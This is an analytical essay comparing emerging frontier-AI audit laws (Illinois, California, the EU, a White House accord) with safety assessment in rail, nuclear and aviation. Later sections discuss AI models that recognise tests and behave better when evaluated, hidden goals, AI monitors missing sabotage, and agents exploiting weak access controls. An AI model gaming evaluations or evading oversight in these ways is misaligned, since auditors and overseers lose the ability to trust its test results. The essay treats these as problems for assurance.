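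The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's governor signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown the state they can assess an AI system's risks (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering.

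European rail law requires independent safety assessments and provides for approving the assessors in the same regulation. Illinois requires audits of AI developers but has no scheme for approving auditors. California will approve auditors but doesn't require developers to use them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, but lets them do so themselves. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They may skip the independent testing if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator.

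President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a single page, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

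No federal statute overrode the Illinois audit requirement at the start of December 2026, but Congress could still change it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would set national standards for independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, it would also have stopped states from placing new audit duties on AI developers. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stronger state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

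### The practices side by side

| Practice | Rail, nuclear power and aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and payment | The company hires the rail assessor; Boeing employed the FAA's delegates; the state employs nuclear inspectors | The developer chooses the auditor and normally pays |
| Remit | The client sets it in rail; nuclear inspectors choose for themselves | Illinois: compliance with the act and the developer's own framework. Accord: whether controls work as intended |
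| Competence | EU rail assessment bodies need accreditation or state recognition | Illinois: "demonstrated competence". California: criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 |
| Access | Nuclear inspectors can insist on evidence; the FAA saw what Boeing submitted | Illinois: all materials reasonably necessary. Elsewhere: whatever the contract allows |
| Closing a finding | The assessor accepts the answer or leaves the finding open | Accord: the developer's board makes sure that someone fixes the problem. Illinois: no procedure |
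| Reassessment after change | A significant change to a railway needs a new assessment | Illinois: once a year, whatever has changed |
| Power to stop release | The regulator can refuse permission | No auditor has it; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

An Illinois developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. California's designated organisations will work under a similar rule and may charge reasonable market rates. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

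A developer can also gain from choice when every auditor is honest. Suppose three firms judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of concluding that a doubtful developer has substantially complied. A developer that has to take the first firm passes 30% of the time. One that can find out which of the three is most sympathetic passes with probability

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The Illinois act requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so it would be hard to commission several audits and hide the unfavorable ones. But the audit provisions don't prohibit the developer from talking to several firms before hiring one.

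The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest" either. The term might cover a joint sales business like the one Anthropic has with the owner of its first embedded evaluator. It might also cover the free model access that METR accepts in place of a fee. That would be odd, because METR has tried harder than any other reviewer to avoid payment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules. Auditors would disclose every financial relationship with a developer, standard contract terms would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A regulator could, for instance, collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors itself. Some of the paper's many contributors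 work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if the proposals were adopted, although this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

An early draft of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The law as passed dropped this waiting period and only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

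### Checking a company against its own framework

The Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that requires a framework. The developer writes that framework and defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous.

Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that scores above 80% on a test of weapons knowledge. The auditor finds that staff ran the test properly, that the model scored 74%, and that the release committee saw the result. The developer has kept its promise, and the auditor could sign the report without asking whether 80% was a sensible limit or whether the test measures what a terrorist would need to know.

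The wording of the accord is narrower still. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a verifier's job, and it leaves out the assessor's job of judging whether the intention was right. An auditor given this task might have found little wrong with the 737 MAX's flight control software, which responded to a false sensor reading much as Boeing had designed it to.

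European rail assessors had the same argument over process and substance, and settled on substance in 2019. There is still a good case for frontier AI to start with process. In the 2025 paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed reviews that would check only whether a company follows its own framework. They expected these reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage the company's reputation. An auditor does not need a theory of how AI systems behave to establish that a company skipped a promised test, which outsiders currently have little chance of discovering.

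The Illinois act also gives a determined auditor some room for judgment. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A weak framework will be harder to defend as those standards improve, but for now the auditor would have very little to compare it with.

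Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test the company's claims as well as its compliance, using metrics the auditors choose. They also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. One reason is to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines part of a system and draws a conclusion about all of it. Google DeepMind's safety case contained this error, according to its reviewers.

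### How much confidence an audit gives

A clean report means little unless readers know how likely a badly run developer was to fail the audit. Suppose a superficial audit passes 95% of well-run developers and 80% of badly run ones. A reader who began with even odds should be only 54% confident that a developer with a clean report is well run. If a more searching audit passes 90% of well-run developers and 30% of badly run ones, the same reader should be 75% confident. Both reports might use the word "complied", so readers need some way to tell how searching the audit was.

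Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best that anyone was doing in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend that the most advanced developers aim for the second soon. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

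These resemble the four safety integrity levels (SILs), but they grade how much to trust the auditor's conclusion, while SILs grade how dependable the system must be. The two could be combined, much as the Yellow Book required a more independent assessor at each higher SIL. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon would then need a more thorough audit than one whose model could not.

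No American law yet requires auditors to state the level of their audit. The Illinois report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader could work out roughly how deep the audit went, but someone who read only the developer's summary might not be able to.

### Approving auditors before there are standards

AI auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", have demonstrated competence, and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Accountants have generally accepted standards, but no comparable standards exist for judging whether an AI model could escape its developer's control.

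The California Chamber of Commerce used this gap to oppose AB 1405. Its witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" and told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The objection is sound, even though many of the chamber's members would rather not pay for audits. Registration would show that a firm had filed its details and accepted rules on independence and integrity, but a customer could easily take it as a sign that the firm was good at auditing AI.

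That doesn't mean legislators should have waited. Britain's railways used independent assessors for years while, as far as Cheeseman could tell in 2017, no one was checking the assessors. Standards tend to develop as assessors do the work. SB 813 requires working groups to help the state identify standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It also lists grounds the agency must consider for suspending an auditor, such as conflicts of interest and poor documentation. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst who has predicted that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit", told MLex (2026) that the laws build infrastructure for later audit requirements.

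The two states' schedules are poorly aligned, however. The first Illinois audits could begin on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for deciding what qualifies an auditor. California's register does not have to open until a year later.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and the companies promise only to meet regularly to establish standards. Desai (2026) calls the deal's weakness a "giant loophole" in *Schellman CEO*, whose subtitle is about who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from strict oversight of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve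 its standards.

A federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the government license the auditors that large developers hire, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would work there.

### Access, and what happens to a finding

On paper, Illinois gives auditors better access than the FAA had to Boeing's internal analysis of the 737 MAX. Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects trade secrets but makes it hard for auditors to compare documents they read months apart.

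The auditor is entitled only to what the audit needs, so a narrow remit also limits access. If the audit is about compliance, a developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need raw transcripts of a model's behaviour. The act also refers to "materials", which might not include staff interviews or a chance to test the model. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to staff interviews, model internals and training processes, among other things. Interviews were also a weak point in METR's first review of Anthropic.

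Illinois does more to help employees speak up. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, each large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and send quarterly summaries to directors. Employees can also call a state hotline, which would have been useful to the aviation delegates who had to raise concerns inside Boeing first.

The rules are weakest on what happens after an auditor finds a problem. The Illinois auditor describes and explains each material deviation and may recommend improvements. The audit provisions set no deadline for the developer to respond, and nobody has to accept or reject the response. A new auditor could start the following year without following up on the previous year's findings. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own directors makes sure that problems are fixed, so the developer in effect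 decides when findings against it are closed.

The assessor on the Cambrian line closed its own finding on poor evidence, so giving an outside assessor control over findings doesn't guarantee that they are closed properly. But that assessor could have left the finding open, and the client's review panel would then have seen it. An AI audit could copy this with little extra work by requiring each report to list the previous year's findings, the developer's answer to each, and whether the auditor accepts that answer.

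### Yearly audits and monthly releases

Google DeepMind limited its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to successors within four months. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, it will release three models between annual audits. A model that comes out in February might first feature in an audit the following January. By the time the developer publishes the report in March, it will have released three newer models.

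The Illinois act does require a developer to publish its own summary of the risks and the extent to which outsiders helped to assess them, before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The developer's framework explains how the company decides when a modification is substantial. Boeing was similarly free to decide that a stronger flight control system did not need a new safety assessment. A company proposing a change to a European railway also decides whether the change is significant, but if it decides that it is, an assessment body that took no part in the change has to examine it.

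Internal use is harder for outsiders to follow. The act counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone else, so a company could use a new model in its own research for months without publishing anything about it. But the company must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Its framework must also cover internal use, so internal use falls within the audit.

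Findings could also expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds. The finding would lapse if the developer changed any of those conditions. At the level crossing, a finding that the warning time was adequate would lapse if the railway raised the speed limit. An auditor would still examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture at intervals. Automated checks would detect changes to the software, and a new release or serious incident would lead to an extra review.

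Lapsed findings matter most if they prevent the developer from using the model, and this is where frontier AI differs most from the older industries. Britain's nuclear regulator can refuse to let a reactor start, while an Illinois auditor can only write a report, though the state may impose civil penalties for breaking the act. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the audit provisions do not bar a model because of a bad audit. SB 813 explicitly does not require an audit to develop or deploy an AI system.

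The European Commission has had powers since August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. This is closer to nuclear regulation, but a British nuclear company has to satisfy the regulator beforehand, whereas an AI developer can release a model without permission and the Commission then has to find a reason to act.

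Requiring every model to wait for approval would have real drawbacks. If an assessor needed three months and the developer released a model every four, each model would spend most of its commercial life waiting. METR spent nine weeks on one section of an Anthropic report. A developer could shorten the delay by showing its argument to the assessor during training, as reactor designers do before anyone has chosen a site. The US government has at least considered an early look. According to Crowell & Moring, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release.

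### What an assessor cannot borrow from older industries

A level crossing's designer can use the weight of the barriers and the power of the motor to calculate how long the barriers will take to fall. The developers of a large AI model know how they trained it, but no accepted theory lets anyone predict from the training or the finished model how it will behave in a new situation.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for systems based on machine learning. They propose relying on the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can assess by traditional methods. The UK EPR's designers took a comparable step when they added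 a backup with no computer in it.

The difficulty is that a guard often has to recognise the threat it guards against. A mechanical interlock can stop a barrier motor, but a monitor that detects sabotage in a thousand lines of code will probably be an AI model too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI and suggest using several different ones. An assessor then has to ask whether two models with similar training data would miss the same sabotage.

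Existing assessors would probably be most useful for checking a developer's access controls, logging, shutdown procedures and isolated test environments. These are ordinary engineering, and the methods for finding a shared power supply work on them almost unchanged. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through weaknesses in that sort of engineering. A rail assessor could have helped find those weaknesses, but could do little to determine whether a model has hidden goals.

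Assessors of frontier AI also lack an agreed list of hazards. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised access to other systems. Illinois adds nuclear weapons and models that evade control, but excludes risks below its thresholds for casualties and damage. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Two competent auditors could each follow an official list and miss half the hazards on the other's. The nuclear industry also argues about its hazards, as the tsunami at Fukushima showed, but its inspectors agree that tsunamis belong on the list.

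Testing is less reliable for a further reason. Barriers do not know when an engineer is timing them, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose it would do something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks in ordinary use, and recognises and passes 90% of tests. The chance of n clean results is then

(1 − 0.0001 × 0.1)ⁿ.

This falls to 1% only after about 460,000 tests, ten times as many as the level crossing needed. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will be enough. The tester also doesn't know the 90% figure, so can't just multiply by ten. It is more reliable to make tests harder to recognise, for example by copying real tasks, and to monitor the model in use.

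In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers' safety frameworks draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and don't adequately explain which risks are tolerable. They also warn that extra effort doesn't make methods for everyday software adequate for critical systems, because these need orders of magnitude more confidence. British nuclear inspectors reached a similar view when they limited the reliability anyone could claim for a computer.

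### Useful discipline or unearned comfort

Some people think these gaps make formal audits of frontier AI premature, while others think they make them urgent. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a supporter of AB 1405, told the legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. The two kinds of audit are similar in that outsiders can inspect neither a company's books nor its models. But a financial auditor can count the money in a bank account, while an AI auditor has no equivalent way to check a model for hidden goals and has to rely on an argument.

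Bloomfield and Rushby are perhaps the most useful source, because they list the gaps and still recommend assurance cases. A developer that has to state its claim precisely may discover that it hasn't defined the system or decided how much risk is acceptable. It can fix both without any advance in AI theory. METR got Anthropic to correct parts of its pilot report by asking for details, which is a normal part of assessment.

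The Nimrod safety case shows that a poor assessment can be worse than none, because QinetiQ's attendance at meetings helped reassure the project team. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, and the first challenge they discuss is that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

California's law, SB 813, gives companies another reason to commission audits. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This could encourage careful developers to pay for serious work, but it could also create demand for the cheapest audit that a court will consider. The state will publish a notice that it endorses no AI system, but a jury may give more weight to the auditor's official designation.

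On balance, the case for auditing now is stronger, provided each report prominently states what the auditor did not examine. Without audits, the public has only the developer's word, which can also give false comfort. But the sceptics are right about the label, because most readers of a one-page summary that calls a developer "independently audited" would infer more than an audit of compliance can support.

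### Old weaknesses, and those that AI makes worse

Assessors' narrow remits, their payment by the company they assess, and their reliance on other reviewers' work all carry over to AI almost unchanged. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting federal rules that are at least equivalent, including on audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes. SB 813 directs the state to accept reports written for similar requirements where practicable. Both provisions save duplicated work, like the European rule that one country must accept another's rail assessment, but they will also let a weak first audit satisfy several authorities at once. On the Cambrian line, the assessor accepted a French review without establishing what the reviewers had looked at. A state official who receives a federal audit report will need to find out what the auditors examined.

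Other weaknesses, such as the shortage of experts, get worse in frontier AI. Every specialised industry has this shortage, and Europe's railways allow in-house assessors partly because of it. In frontier AI, a few organisations do much of the outside assessment of several developers. Suppose an assessor has a 20% chance of overlooking a certain kind of hazard. If five developers each have a different assessor, and the assessors make independent mistakes, the chance that all five overlook it is about 1 in 3,000. If one assessor reviews all five developers, that chance is 1 in 5. Real assessors read the same papers and train in the same places, so using five would reduce the risk by less than this, but would still reduce it.

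Frontier AI also shares the schedule pressure seen on the 737 MAX, but Boeing had years to develop the aircraft, while an AI assessor may have weeks, and the developer may change the model during that time. Because models change quickly, fixed rules also go out of date quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that when a panel in December 2026 discussed a proposal to block state AI laws for three years, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In Illinois, about 18 months will pass between the signing of the state's law and the start of the first audit.

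Assessors' use of AI tools is a newer difficulty. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already relied on AI agents for much of their analysis. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also summarise information too secret for the auditor to see. If the summary comes from the model under audit, or a closely related one, a single fault could affect both the model's behaviour and the auditor's evidence about it. Illinois auditors must describe their methods in the report, and that description should name any AI model they used to review the evidence.
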